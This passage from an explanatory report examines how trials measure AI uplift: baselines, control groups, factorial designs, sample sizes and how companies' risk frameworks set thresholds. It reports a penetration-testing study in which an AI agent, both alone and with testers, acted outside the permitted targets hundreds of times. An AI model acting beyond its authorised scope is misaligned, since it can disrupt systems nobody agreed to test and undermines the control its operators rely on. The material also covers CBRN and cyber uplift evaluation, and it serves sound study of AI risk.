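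In the original coding, 60 of the 77 people in the AI group had requested materials, and 56 of those 60 had requested the correct ones. Only 12 of those 56 succeeded. The other 44 therefore appeared to have chosen the right materials and then failed in the laboratory, which would be strong evidence that they lacked practical skill.

But many of those 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were correct. Rodriguez and colleagues used the notebooks to find out what each person had actually used in their last attempt. The picture changed a great deal:

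| What happened to the 77 people with AI | Original coding | Reanalysis |
|---|---|---|
| Never requested materials | 17 | 17 |
| Chose the wrong pieces | 4 | 27 |
| Chose the right pieces but the wrong method | not separated | 4 |
| Made a workable choice but didn't succeed | 44 | 17 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

Only 29 people reached the hands-on work with a workable choice, and 12 of them succeeded. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore say the success rate at this stage could be as high as 41%, compared with 21% if all 56 people are counted as having chosen correctly. Practical skill was thus a smaller barrier than the original coding implied. It remained a barrier for many, since 17 people failed even with a workable choice, although some may have run out of time.

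The 41% success rate comes only from people who found a workable combination. They were probably more careful than the rest, or better at getting good answers from a model, and they may also have been better in the laboratory. If the 31 people who used the wrong pieces or method had chosen well and succeeded at the same rate, about 13 more would have finished. That would have doubled the AI group's success rate on this task from 16% to about 32%, but assuming they would have done as well is probably too optimistic.

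Counting only the last attempt could also distort the figure. If someone chose the right pieces, made a mistake in the hands-on work, wrongly blamed the choice and switched to other pieces, the reanalysis would record a wrong choice. That would make the hands-on work look easier than it was. Someone who found the right combination only in the final week would have had little time to practise, so a failure would make the hands-on work look harder than it was.

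A more serious limitation is that Rodriguez and colleagues describe recoding only the AI group. Hong and colleagues had found that both groups requested the correct materials at similar rates, but their coding proved too generous for the AI group. Without the same check on the internet-only group, the reanalysis can explain why many people with AI failed, but not why they did no better than people without it.

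The final success rates of 16% and 18% are compatible with three explanations. If the internet-only group chose wrongly as often as the AI group, the models were no better than a search engine at this step. If the internet-only group chose wrongly less often, bad advice may have reduced the AI group's success. If it chose wrongly more often, AI helped with the choice, but the AI group lost its advantage during the hands-on work. Recoding the internet-only group's choices from their notebooks in the same way would help to decide between these explanations.

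Some people may have made wrong choices because they ignored a correct answer or left out information that the model needed. But the transcripts show that the models often gave incorrect advice, especially when people wrote poor prompts. Poor use and wrong advice therefore overlap, since a clearer question or a better model might have prevented the same mistake.

### What newer models would change

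Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes and handled poorly written prompts much better. This matters especially for novices, who are the least likely to write a good prompt or notice a wrong answer. The user's skill is less important when a model can interpret a confused question.

The comparison is good evidence that Active Site's trial understates how much a current model could help with on-screen choices. But nobody tested the newer models' answers in the laboratory, so the comparison can't show how many more novices would finish. Better advice on the choice would have done nothing for the 17 people who had already made a workable choice and still failed. It might have helped some of the 17 who never requested any materials, if it had made the task seem manageable. A new trial could well find a larger effect, but its size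 would depend on how many people follow the better advice and can then carry out the work.

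## How does the choice of baseline change the conclusion?

Active Site found no clear difference between novices with chatbots and novices with only the internet. If the internet-only group had been given nothing, the chatbots would probably have looked very useful, even though the people with AI would have done the same work.

The researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed described control groups with anything from basic web search to other software or the help of a human expert. One pointed out that every control group has some technology. Programmers had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to older tools. The interviewees wanted researchers to name the tool or way of working that AI would replace, and to choose a baseline that fits the decision the study is meant to inform.

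| Baseline | Decision it serves |
|---|---|
| People with no tools | Whether to provide AI where people have nothing else, which is rare |
| People with web search | Whether AI adds much to what people can already find |
| People with last year's AI | Whether to release, buy or restrict a new model |
| A human expert or teammate | Whether AI can replace someone they would otherwise have to recruit |
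| The model working alone | Whether a person improves the result, and whether a lack of skill limits the risk |

The conclusion can change with the baseline, even within one study. At Procter & Gamble, AI helped compared with working alone but not compared with working in a pair.

### Penetration testers, with and without AI

Penetration testers attack an organisation's computers with its permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people and paired them mainly by their experience of this work. They randomly chose one person in each pair to use an AI agent that combined Anthropic's Claude Code software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The other person could not use any language model.

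Every participant had eight hours and the same permitted targets, test network and flat fee. Because time and instructions were equal, the difference between the groups' results is close to the model's contribution. The study also included one run of the same AI system without a person.

Experts checked each reported weakness and gave it between 1 and 8 points, depending on how serious it was.

| | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone (one run) |
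|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Average number of confirmed weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Found a weakness in the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Total actions outside the permitted targets | 8 | 505 | 73 |

People with AI scored about 39 points more than people without it, or two and a half times as much. They also found weaknesses on an average of 5.7 machines and other targets, compared with 2.55 for people without AI. The person with AI had the higher score in 18 of the 20 pairs. But the AI raised typical scores far more than the best ones. The highest score, 158, went to someone without AI, while the highest score with AI was 135.

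People with AI scored 10 points lower on average than the AI alone, and at least half of them scored below 76. Running the AI cost about 5% of the testers' fees, so a company that cared only about the score might do without the testers.

It could regret that decision, because the AI alone never got beyond the outer part of the network. The AI kept working on a system where it was finding many separate weaknesses. When one tester's AI stalled on the same system, the tester told it to try another, and the AI then got further into the network. Yu and colleagues concluded that people and AI together can achieve what neither easily achieves alone.

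The comparison with people without AI has much better evidence than the comparison with the AI alone, which had only one run. If the AI alone had the same 65% chance of reaching the internal network as people with AI, a single run would still fail about a third of the time. The 76 points are just as uncertain, because another run might have scored far more or far less.

A company that hires testers also has to consider risks and extra work that the score doesn't measure. Three-quarters of the people with AI went outside the permitted targets, which in real work could disrupt systems that nobody had agreed to test. Experts checked 411 reported weaknesses from the AI group, compared with 139 from the other group, and rejected about a quarter of the AI group's. The eight-hour limit didn't include this checking.

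These burdens matter much less in an assessment of misuse, because a criminal doesn't have to keep to a list of permitted targets or write a report. The finding about the internal network matters more. But the participants were matched on their testing experience and weren't selected as novices, so the study can't show how much the same AI would help someone who had never done this work.

### Good models and unsuccessful users

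The gap between how well a model does alone and how well people do with it can be much larger. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do next, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three AI models or whatever they would normally use at home.

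Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2%, which was no better than the control group.

People using the models named the condition about 60 percentage points less often than the models did alone. When the baseline is people using their usual sources, the models didn't help. A health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot needs the comparison with usual sources, while a developer trying to improve the chatbot needs the comparison with the models alone. That comparison shows that the models had the medical knowledge but something went wrong in the conversation. For example, people often left out important details or didn't recognise the right suggestion when the model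 made it.

The models dated from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking for missing details. But as with Zhang and colleagues' novices, testing the models alone would have overstated what people achieved with them. Such tests can also understate it, since most of the penetration testers got further into the network than the AI did alone. A model's score when tested alone is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on what people can do with it.

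### The same AI users and a better control group

Suppose 63% of people with AI succeed at a task. In the first year, the control group uses ordinary web search and 25% succeed. By the second year, search engines answer many questions with AI, and 45% of the control group succeed. The AI users have the same model as before and still succeed 63% of the time. (These success rates are invented, although 63% and 25% were also the average scores in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4.)

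| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Success with AI | 63% | 63% |
| Success in the control group | 25% | 45% |
| Difference | 38 points | 18 points |
| Ratio of success rates | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Ratio of odds | 5.1 | 2.1 |

Every measure of uplift has fallen, even though the AI users are just as able as before. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that at least doubled people's success, it would have to provide them in the first year but not in the second.

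The smaller figure is right for some decisions, such as whether the company should withhold the model. Withholding it in the second year stops 18 people in every 100 from succeeding, because 45 would succeed anyway. But a government that wants to know how many people can do something dangerous should be more worried in the second year, because 45 in 100 can now do it without the model, up from 25. Readers can't see this change from the ratio alone, so a report should also give both success rates.

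It also matters which company's AI helped the control group. If the search engine's AI came from the company whose new product is being tested, that company's earlier product would make the new one look safer by raising the baseline.

How well people use AI also changes over time. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees said that studies often don't separate how well people use AI today from how well they would use it a few years after a model's release. A trial at launch measures the first. The second may matter more for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the company can't withdraw the model once people have learned to use it well.

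### Ratios and differences when success is rare

Both the difference and the ratio can mislead when few people succeed. If N people attempt something, the extra harm to expect from AI is

N × (p₁ − p₀) × H,

where p₁ and p₀ are the chances of success with and without AI, and H is the harm from each success. For useful work, H would be the benefit instead.

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt an office task worth $100, and AI raises their success rate from 40% to 60%. The new rate is only 1.5 times the old one, but it adds 200 successes, worth $20,000. Now suppose 1,000 people each attempt an attack that would kill 1,000 people, and AI raises their success rate from 0.1% to 0.3%. The rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, but that means two more successful attacks and 2,000 more deaths. AI has tripled the expected deaths, but that ratio alone isn't enough to calculate how many people would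 die. The calculation assumes that AI doesn't change how many people try.

A ratio may be easier to apply outside the trial than a difference in percentage points. Suppose AI raises volunteers' success rate on a simplified task from 40% to 60%. For a real attacker with a 0.1% chance of success, a 1.5-fold increase is more plausible than a gain of 20 percentage points. But the ratio may not hold either, because a real attack may include a step that the simplified task left out and that AI can't help with.

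Ratios are unstable when few people in the control group succeed. In the penetration-testing study, people with AI were 4.3 times as likely to find a weakness in the internal network. If one more person without AI had found one, the ratio would have dropped to 3.3, while the difference in success rates would have dropped only from 50 percentage points to 45. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio can't be calculated.

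The study's figures for forbidden actions are even more sensitive. The AI group took 63 times as many as the other group, but four people took 87% of them. Without those four and their partners, the ratio falls to about 8. The share of people who took any such action is a steadier measure. It was 75% with AI and 10% without.

### Three standards for one model

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tried to settle these choices before collecting any data. Their framework for evaluating chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) uplift, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, requires researchers to specify who counts as a non-expert, which threats the study covers, and how much better plans must be before the uplift counts as "material".

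The team, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, then applied the framework to an unreleased model. They recruited 527 non-experts to write plans for imaginary attacks. Some had the model, and others had only public tools, mainly a search engine. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which group had written them.

Gupta and colleagues judged the model by three different standards:

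- Compared with public tools, it gave material uplift only in the radiological domain.
- Compared with an expert teacher, its instruction was good enough to pass the test in all four domains. Specialists gave an expert-level rating in 19% to 69% of cases, and the test required 10%.
- Compared with the record of real plots, plans written with the model passed both tests of likely success in the radiological domain, one of two in the chemical domain, and none in the other two.

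Headlines reporting expert-level help in all four domains and material uplift in only one would both be accurate. The comparison with public tools is the most relevant to a decision about releasing the model, because the other two standards looked only at plans written with AI. Some of the historical thresholds were as low as 2% or 3% because so few real plots had caused mass casualties, so plans written with a search engine might have passed them too.

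The comparison with public tools had two parts. In one, people wrote a plan from scratch with or without the model. In the other, people who had spent six hours on a plan without the model came back and spent four more hours revising it with the model. The baseline for the revised plan was the same person's first plan, but nobody revised a plan without AI. Any improvement could therefore have come from the model, the four extra hours or a fresh look at the work.

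Gupta and colleagues count uplift as material only if a measure improves in both parts, which limits the effect of the extra time. But the extra time still weakens their separate finding that the model helped people improve the practical side of existing chemical plans.

The rule also requires an improvement of at least 10% of the scale, which is 10 percentage points when specialists rate the chance of success from 0 to 100%. A rise from 2% to 6% would triple the chance but fall short of that minimum. Estimates can be this low in practice, as technical specialists put the chance of mass casualties from biological plans written with the model at only 2.6%. A minimum difference is a sensible way to ignore trivial gains on common tasks, but it could also exclude a serious increase in the chance of a rare disaster.

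After the study, the company added safeguards against the radiological uplift and repeated the test. The model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

### How risk thresholds state their baseline

AI companies' published rules for when a model needs stronger safeguards often depend on a comparison with a baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) puts a model in the "High" category for biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, relative to "unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". For AI research, the baseline is OpenAI's own researchers in 2024. A model is High if it helps them as much as giving each one a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant.

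The 2021 baseline excludes ChatGPT and its successors, so later improvements in AI can't raise it. This avoids the problem in the invented example. But volunteers in a trial have to search today's internet, so the trial will probably find less uplift than a comparison with the 2021 baseline would.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, it treated the product as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, without waiting for definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. By July 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company was treating all three models in a new family as High, including the fastest and cheapest. OpenAI can still use a threshold that all three models cross to decide to keep its safeguards on, but not to determine which model adds the most risk.

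To describe how much a model has improved, a company has to compare it with other models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) names GPT-5.2 Thinking as the main model for comparison. OpenAI therefore measures improvement against a moving baseline but uses a fixed one to decide whether a model is dangerous.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses both a dated and an undated baseline on a single scale. The middle tier for biology and chemistry keeps the 2021 baseline. The lowest tier is for models that give experts minor help or that offer little advantage over public information or search engines, with no date specified for that comparison. As search engines improve, a model could fit both tiers because it offers little advantage over current search engines but a large one over the tools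 of 2021.

The 2021 wording may change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework's thresholds to classify a new model.

Meta's baseline differs from OpenAI's. It includes existing AI as well as textbooks and the internet, according to Gupta and colleagues' comparison of published frameworks. Each new model from any company can therefore raise Meta's baseline, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold but not Meta's.

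Governments have been less specific about dates. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) covers the risk that a model will materially contribute to a catastrophe, such as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. It excludes information that people can already get in much the same form from a public source other than a general-purpose AI model. The law's baseline can therefore rise as textbooks and websites improve, but not as other companies' chatbots do. The risk categories in OpenAI's governance framework, which reflect the European rules, refer to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers but don't specify how high those barriers were before.

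### Marginal risk and the boiling frog

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) made the best-known case for a moving baseline in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that models whose weights anyone can download should be judged by their *marginal risk*, the risk they add to what people can already do with existing technology. They said an assessment should state its assumptions, identify a specific threat, and describe the existing risk and defences before asking what the model adds and whether the defences would be enough. When they reviewed research on several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, they found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk.

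The argument is strong for a single decision. Restricting a model also takes it away from people who would use it well, and gains little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere.

But a series of reasonable decisions can add up to a large change. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that doesn't notice the water slowly heating up. Suppose a company restricts any model that raises novices' success at a dangerous task by more than 10 points. In this invented example, it releases four models:

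| What novices have | Success | Gain over the previous row | Gain over search alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search alone | 20% | | |
| First model | 26% | 6 points | 6 points |
| Second model | 32% | 6 points | 12 points |
| Third model | 38% | 6 points | 18 points |
| Fourth model | 44% | 6 points | 24 points |

If the company uses the previous model as its baseline, it never restricts anything, and novices' success more than doubles. Using search alone as the baseline would lead it to restrict the second model and every later one.

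Someone who defends measuring marginal risk could reply that the moving baseline was right each time. Once the third model is public, withholding the fourth prevents only 6 of the 24 points of increase. Using the fixed baseline would lead the company to give up a useful product for a small gain in safety.

This reply works if the earlier models are out of the company's control, because competitors released them or people have already downloaded the weights. It's much weaker if all four models belong to the company and run on its own computers. The company could then add safeguards to the earlier ones or withdraw them, so it shouldn't treat their risk as fixed. A reasonable baseline for a release decision would include what attackers could still get if the company restricted all its own models.

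Competition makes the problem harder, because each company can point to the others' models. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the company may relax its own requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability (the framework's two danger levels) without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm what the other developer has done and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

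OpenAI measures a model's capability against a 2021 baseline, but can adjust its safeguards to match the world as it is now. The conditions on those adjustments would stop it from becoming the least careful company, but the least careful company could still influence how careful OpenAI is. OpenAI could also miss a gradual rise in overall risk if it compared each relaxation of its safeguards only with the one before. Comparing each relaxation with the original safeguards would show the total change.

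## Which study designs can separate the model from guidance, time and effort?

The baseline determines what AI is compared with. Researchers then have to design the trial so that other differences between the groups don't affect the result. Every way of doing this has drawbacks, and some remove part of what the researchers wanted to measure.

### Equal training and matching screens

If everyone gets the same training, as in OpenAI's and Active Site's trials, the effect of the training can't be mistaken for the effect of the model. Many of the researchers interviewed by McCaslin and colleagues had found that people use AI less than expected, which is a reason to provide training even though omitting it would be cheaper. Some people instead rely on AI too much and forget that they can still search the web.

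The same lesson isn't equally useful to both groups, though. An hour on writing prompts doesn't help people who aren't allowed to use AI, and it might tempt them to break the rules. It would be fairer to give everyone two lessons, one on using AI and one on searching the web well.

In a trial described in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with either AI or traditional resources. AI raised average performance, but some people gained much more than others. Grades and prior knowledge didn't predict who gained most, but skill at getting, filtering and checking the model's answers did. Researchers can measure this skill before assigning people to groups, then make sure each group has a similar mix of skill levels.

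Practice tasks need the same care as training. The trial in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used a deliberately simple practice exercise that gave no guidance on how to solve the much harder task that followed. Participants could get used to the format without learning a method.

The interface may also differ between groups. An AI product may have a better layout, a place for notes or a search box, any of which could help participants without the model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends giving the control group a "placeholder" interface with the same layout and the AI features disabled. Researchers may have to build this themselves. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* reports that the survey software used in its trial couldn't embed a chatbot with the control and record-keeping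 the trial needed.

People given a placeholder can see that it has no AI, so it is not a true placebo and may still change how hard they try. Promising them access to the AI after the trial might reduce this effect a little. A home-made interface may also be worse than the commercial product, in which case the trial will understate what the product can do.

Under the guideline, researchers should also match how much information people can get and how complex their interactions are. This is sensible if it means giving both groups the same documents and search tools. Taken literally, it would rule out the AI itself, since a chatbot gives people information through conversation.

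### A written guide or a human coach

Even when both groups have equal training and identical screens, the control group may have no instructions for the task, so researchers can give it a guide written in advance. If only the control group gets the guide, the trial compares the guide with AI, which is useful to an employer choosing between them. If both groups get the guide, the trial measures what AI adds for people who already have good instructions.

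Whoever writes the guide should know the subject but shouldn't have seen the test questions. A guide that contains the answers leaves AI nothing to add, while a vague one makes AI look better than it is. People may not read a long guide. A small pilot can reveal these problems. In misuse research, a good guide could be dangerous, so researchers would have to write one for a harmless substitute task, which may be easier or harder than the real one.

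A guide can change how much results vary, as well as their average. In Anand's trial, conceptual maps, which show how the ideas in a subject fit together, reduced the variation in people's results. A company that wants every employee to reach a reliable standard might value this even if the best results didn't improve.

Unlike a guide, a human coach can notice when someone has misunderstood, so comparing AI with a coach tests whether AI offers anything beyond responsive help. The comparison is expensive, and the result depends on who the coaches are. If five coaches each help twenty people, one unusually good coach affects a fifth of the group's results. Coaches encourage people as well as informing them, and they may secretly ask a chatbot for answers. Most novices couldn't get such a coach, so a coached group is most useful in addition to an ordinary control group.

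*Principles and Guidelines* asks researchers to justify their choice of control condition, whether it's no tool, a placeholder, a different tool or standard practice. It says the conditions should be identical except for access to AI, and warns against giving only one group training or a better interface. In one of its examples of a bad comparison, the control group gets no extra resources while the AI group also gets a structured workflow. The insurance company did almost exactly this with its training hour.

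### Time limits and measured effort

Even under a fixed time limit, people can divide their time differently. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave undergraduates a timed, supervised assignment in which they studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, with or without AI. Students with AI spent less of their time writing and more of it reading and searching for information. They also enjoyed the learning more and scored higher on a test they took without AI. A smaller advantage remained a week later.

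AI may have helped partly by leaving people more time to read. Researchers could hold reading time equal by giving everyone an hour to read and an hour to write, but that would remove this benefit. The right time limit depends on whether the study is meant to include it.

To learn how AI's effect changes with the time limit, researchers could randomly assign people to shorter and longer limits, but this would require more people. Asking everyone to save their best answer at regular intervals, as Zhang and colleagues did, requires fewer people, but the early answers are harder to interpret. Someone who knows they have 13 hours may spend the first two reading, so their answer after two hours is weak evidence of what they would have produced with a two-hour deadline.

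Effort is harder to assign, so *Principles and Guidelines* recommends measuring it by logging when people start and finish, how long they are active or idle, how often they ask the AI questions and how many times they revise their work. These records could show, for example, that the control group stopped trying halfway through.

The same guideline recommends reporting results both with and without controls for time. It states that AI may make people more motivated, "confounding productivity estimates". This advice is only partly right, because motivation that comes from having AI is part of the total effect, and adjusting for time afterwards may introduce the bias that Montgomery and colleagues demonstrated.

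Elsewhere, the paper warns against drawing conclusions about how AI produced an effect unless the study directly tested this. A better rule would be to report the unadjusted difference as the main result and time spent as a separate result. The adjusted figure can follow, labelled as a rough guess. If the two figures are far apart, the next trial should assign time limits, because more adjustment of the same data can't show which is closer to the model's contribution.

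### The case against close matching

Researchers could remove almost every difference between the conditions they compare. At a symposium on media comparisons during the April 2026 annual meeting of the American Educational Research Association (AERA), education researchers debated whether they should. The strongest objection was that researchers must choose between two bad comparisons. If they compare a rich, realistic use of a new technology with ordinary teaching, they can't tell whether the technology or the new activities produced the gain. If they match everything except the technology, they remove the features that made it interesting, and the question becomes trivial.

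Suppose researchers study students who learn through Socratic dialogue, with ChatGPT asking the questions. A fair control group might have the same dialogue with other students. But people who talk face to face can see each other's expressions, so the researchers move the conversation to text. A classmate's messages may be more personal than ChatGPT's, so the researchers write a script. Students may also have opinions about AI, so the researchers hide whether ChatGPT or a classmate is replying. After these changes, both groups are doing nearly the same thing, and the researchers had no principle for deciding when to stop removing differences.

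At the same symposium, Martella and Lawson proposed in *Media Comparisons* (2026) that studies hold constant only the teaching methods that aren't unique to the technology. If students in virtual reality practise using a pipette, the control group should practise too, because anyone can practise with a real one. Without such comparisons, they argued, schools might adopt technologies that work no better than what they replace, or even worse.

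This rule is hard to apply to chatbots because very little of their help is unique to them. A patient expert can also answer follow-up questions, so matching everything that isn't unique would lead back to the scripted classmate. It makes more sense to count only help that people could really get, as in Clark's replaceability test. For most claims handlers, that includes a printed guide but not an expert at the next desk.

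Researchers can also make a fair comparison by leaving the technology intact and changing what accompanies it, although the objection assumes they have to take something away from it. In an example from *More Nuanced Media Comparisons* (Mulders, 2026), Klingenberg and colleagues added activities such as summarising to a virtual reality lesson, and learners became better at applying what they had learned. Both versions used virtual reality, so the researchers didn't have to imitate it on paper.

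Two designs do something similar for AI. One gives some people a weaker model and others a stronger one, and the other adds AI to good written guidance. In both, people with AI can ask it whatever they like. Neither design can show which feature of a chatbot makes it useful, so the critics are right that this question remains difficult. But a company deciding whether to buy or release a model usually doesn't need to know.

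### Weaker and stronger models

Comparing two models directly gives a result that doesn't depend on how well the control group did, as Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shows. According to Gupta and colleagues' list of earlier studies, people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the internet-only group, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. Dividing the first ratio by the second cancels out the internet-only group's score and shows that people with Opus 4 scored 1.49 times as high as people with Sonnet 4.

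When a study compares two models, researchers can also hide which one each person has, which they can't do when one group has no AI. Both groups then start with the same expectations, although people may guess which model they have from the quality of its answers. The models should run in the same interface with the same tools and safeguards. Otherwise a difference in results might come from a search feature or from how often each model refuses.

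A study that only compares two models can't measure how much either one helps relative to no AI. If both models are good enough for the task, the study will show no difference between them even though each helps a great deal. The difference between two models is also likely to be smaller than the difference between AI and no AI, and detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

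The models must stay the same throughout the trial, too. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a public model had started refusing more requests after an update. The model's name hadn't changed, and the research team couldn't undo the update. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers a fixed version, but the researchers would then depend on the developers' cooperation. When the next model comes out, the team has to recruit new people to test it, because the earlier participants have already done the task.

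### A trial of AI and a written guide

A factorial trial assigns AI and guidance separately, as the Bocconi trial did with ChatGPT and training in reasoning. The smallest version is a 2×2 trial, with two ingredients that people either get or don't get. The insurance company could run one like this:

1. Experienced handlers write a four-page guide to answering claims, without seeing the claims in the test. A few people try it out, and after that nobody changes it.
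2. Every handler takes a short test of claims work and answers questions about their experience with AI.
3. The company sorts handlers into sets of four with similar results. Within each set, it randomly gives one handler search alone, one search and the guide, one search and AI, and one all three.
4. Everyone gets the same lessons in searching and using AI, with no examples from claims work.
5. Everyone has half an hour for each of six claims and can't move on early. Reading the guide counts towards this time. All four groups get the same pay, with the same bonus for good letters.
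6. The company uses one fixed version of the model, blocks other AI on the computers, and runs the groups at separate times so that nobody passes on the guide. Afterwards, people can admit to breaking the rules without losing pay.
7. Two graders score each letter from 0 to 100 without knowing who wrote it. They look for a correct and clear decision, and don't just check whether the letter follows the guide.
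8. Before the trial, the company publishes which comparison matters most. Afterwards, it counts everyone in the group they started in, including people who never opened the guide or the chatbot.

Let Y(a, g) be a group's average score, where a is 1 if the group has AI and g is 1 if it has the guide. Suppose the scores are as follows:

| | No guide | Guide |
|---|---|---|
| Search only | Y(0,0) = 40 | Y(0,1) = 48 |
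| Search and AI | Y(1,0) = 50 | Y(1,1) = 54 |

These four averages answer several different questions:

| Effect | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| AI, for people without the guide | Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) | 10 |
| AI, for people with the guide | Y(1,1) − Y(0,1) | 6 |
| AI, averaged over both | ½[Y(1,0) − Y(0,0) + Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] | 8 |
| Guide, for people without AI | Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) | 8 |
| Guide, for people with AI | Y(1,1) − Y(1,0) | 4 |
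| Guide, averaged over both | ½[Y(0,1) − Y(0,0) + Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] | 6 |
| AI and the guide together | Y(1,1) − Y(0,0) | 14 |
| AI instead of the guide | Y(1,0) − Y(0,1) | 2 |
| Interaction | [Y(1,1) − Y(0,1)] − [Y(1,0) − Y(0,0)] | −4 |

The interaction of −4 means that the chatbot adds 4 fewer points for people who have the guide than for people who don't. If the company is going to hand out the guide anyway, the chatbot will add 6 points. If the company will provide only one of the two, the chatbot will add 2 points more than the guide would.

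### How many people it takes

Let N be the total number of people in the trial and σ the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within a group. To find the average effect of AI, the company compares the half of the people who have it with the half who don't. The standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.

The interaction is a difference between two differences, so it combines the errors of four averages, each based on only a quarter of the people:

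√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The interaction's standard error is therefore twice that of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as large. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting the interaction as reliably takes 4² = 16 times as many people. Andrew Gelman (2018) explains this in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* and checked the standard errors by simulation. With 1,000 people and a standard deviation of 10, they were 0.63 for the average effect and 1.26 for the interaction.

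Trials commonly aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance threshold. For that, the effect has to be 2.8 times its standard error. If σ is 20 in the insurance trial, detecting the average AI effect of 8 points takes

N = (2.8 × 2 × 20 / 8)² = 196 people,

or 49 in each group. Detecting the interaction of 4 points takes

N = (2.8 × 4 × 20 / 4)² = 3,136 people.

A trial with only 196 people has about a 10% chance of detecting the interaction. Estimates from the few trials that detected it would average about 14 points when the true value is 4, because the standard error is so big that only an unusually large estimate can be significant.

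The factor of 16 depends on the interaction being half the size of the average effect, which Gelman treats as a reasonable starting point. If a guide and a chatbot provide much the same help, the interaction could be larger and easier to detect:

| AI effect without / with guide | Average effect | Size of interaction | People needed to detect the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 / 6 points | 8 points | 4 points | 3,136 |
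| 12 / 4 points | 8 points | 8 points | 784 |
| 16 / 0 points | 8 points | 16 points | 196 |

*Principles and Guidelines* says that testing an interaction takes about four times the sample needed to test a main effect. That is true only when the two effects are equally large, as in the middle row. If the company used this rule and the interaction were 4 points, the trial would have less than a 30% chance of detecting it.

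The "main effect" here also has to be the effect averaged over people with and without the guide. Gelman noted in a 2023 follow-up that some analyses use the term for the effect in just one group, which is less precise because it uses half the data.

The calculation also assumes that the four groups are the same size, that scores vary equally in each, and that people's results are independent. The company would need more people if it assigned whole offices instead of individuals, or if some handlers ignored the guide or secretly used AI. It would need fewer if the guide made scores less spread out, as Anand's maps did.

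The kind of score also affects how many people a study needs. If graders recorded only whether handlers passed, and about 30% did, a study would need about 1,000 people to detect an 8-point rise in the pass rate and more than 16,000 to detect an interaction half that size. Laboratory trials that record only success or failure are unlikely to detect such an interaction, which is a good reason to score partial progress as well.

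Few trials are close to this large. The 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees had a median of 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. With 110 people, the insurance trial would have about a 55% chance of detecting even the average effect of AI. *Principles and Guidelines* also recommends a stricter significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about what AI causes, which would raise the two totals from 196 and 3,136 to about 330 and 5,300.

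Researchers can make these trials cheaper by adjusting for a skill test taken beforehand. If the test predicts half of the variation in scores, the adjustment roughly halves the number of people needed. A large company that has to introduce a tool in stages anyway could also choose at random who gets it first. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues thought that researchers were missing cheap opportunities of this kind.

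The company can reduce its sample size the most by asking only how much AI helps people who have the guide. That takes two groups, one with the guide and one with the guide and AI. Detecting that 6-point effect takes about 350 people, roughly a ninth of the number needed to detect the interaction. A company that has already decided to use the guide doesn't need the other two groups.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* argues for detailed description over statistical power, on the grounds that regulators and designers don't currently face go/no-go decisions that need a single clear answer. But some AI companies use thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs, so they need to know how large the effect is.

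### What to report

STREAM, McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, has 28 criteria for reports on automated tests of AI models. They don't cover uplift trials, but an appendix offers provisional advice, based on interviews with people who have run them. It asks researchers to report:

- how they chose the task, and whether experts in the subject helped
- how they recruited people, and what they meant by a word such as "novice"
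- what AI training people got, and what experience they already had
- which models people used, and with what safeguards and extra tools
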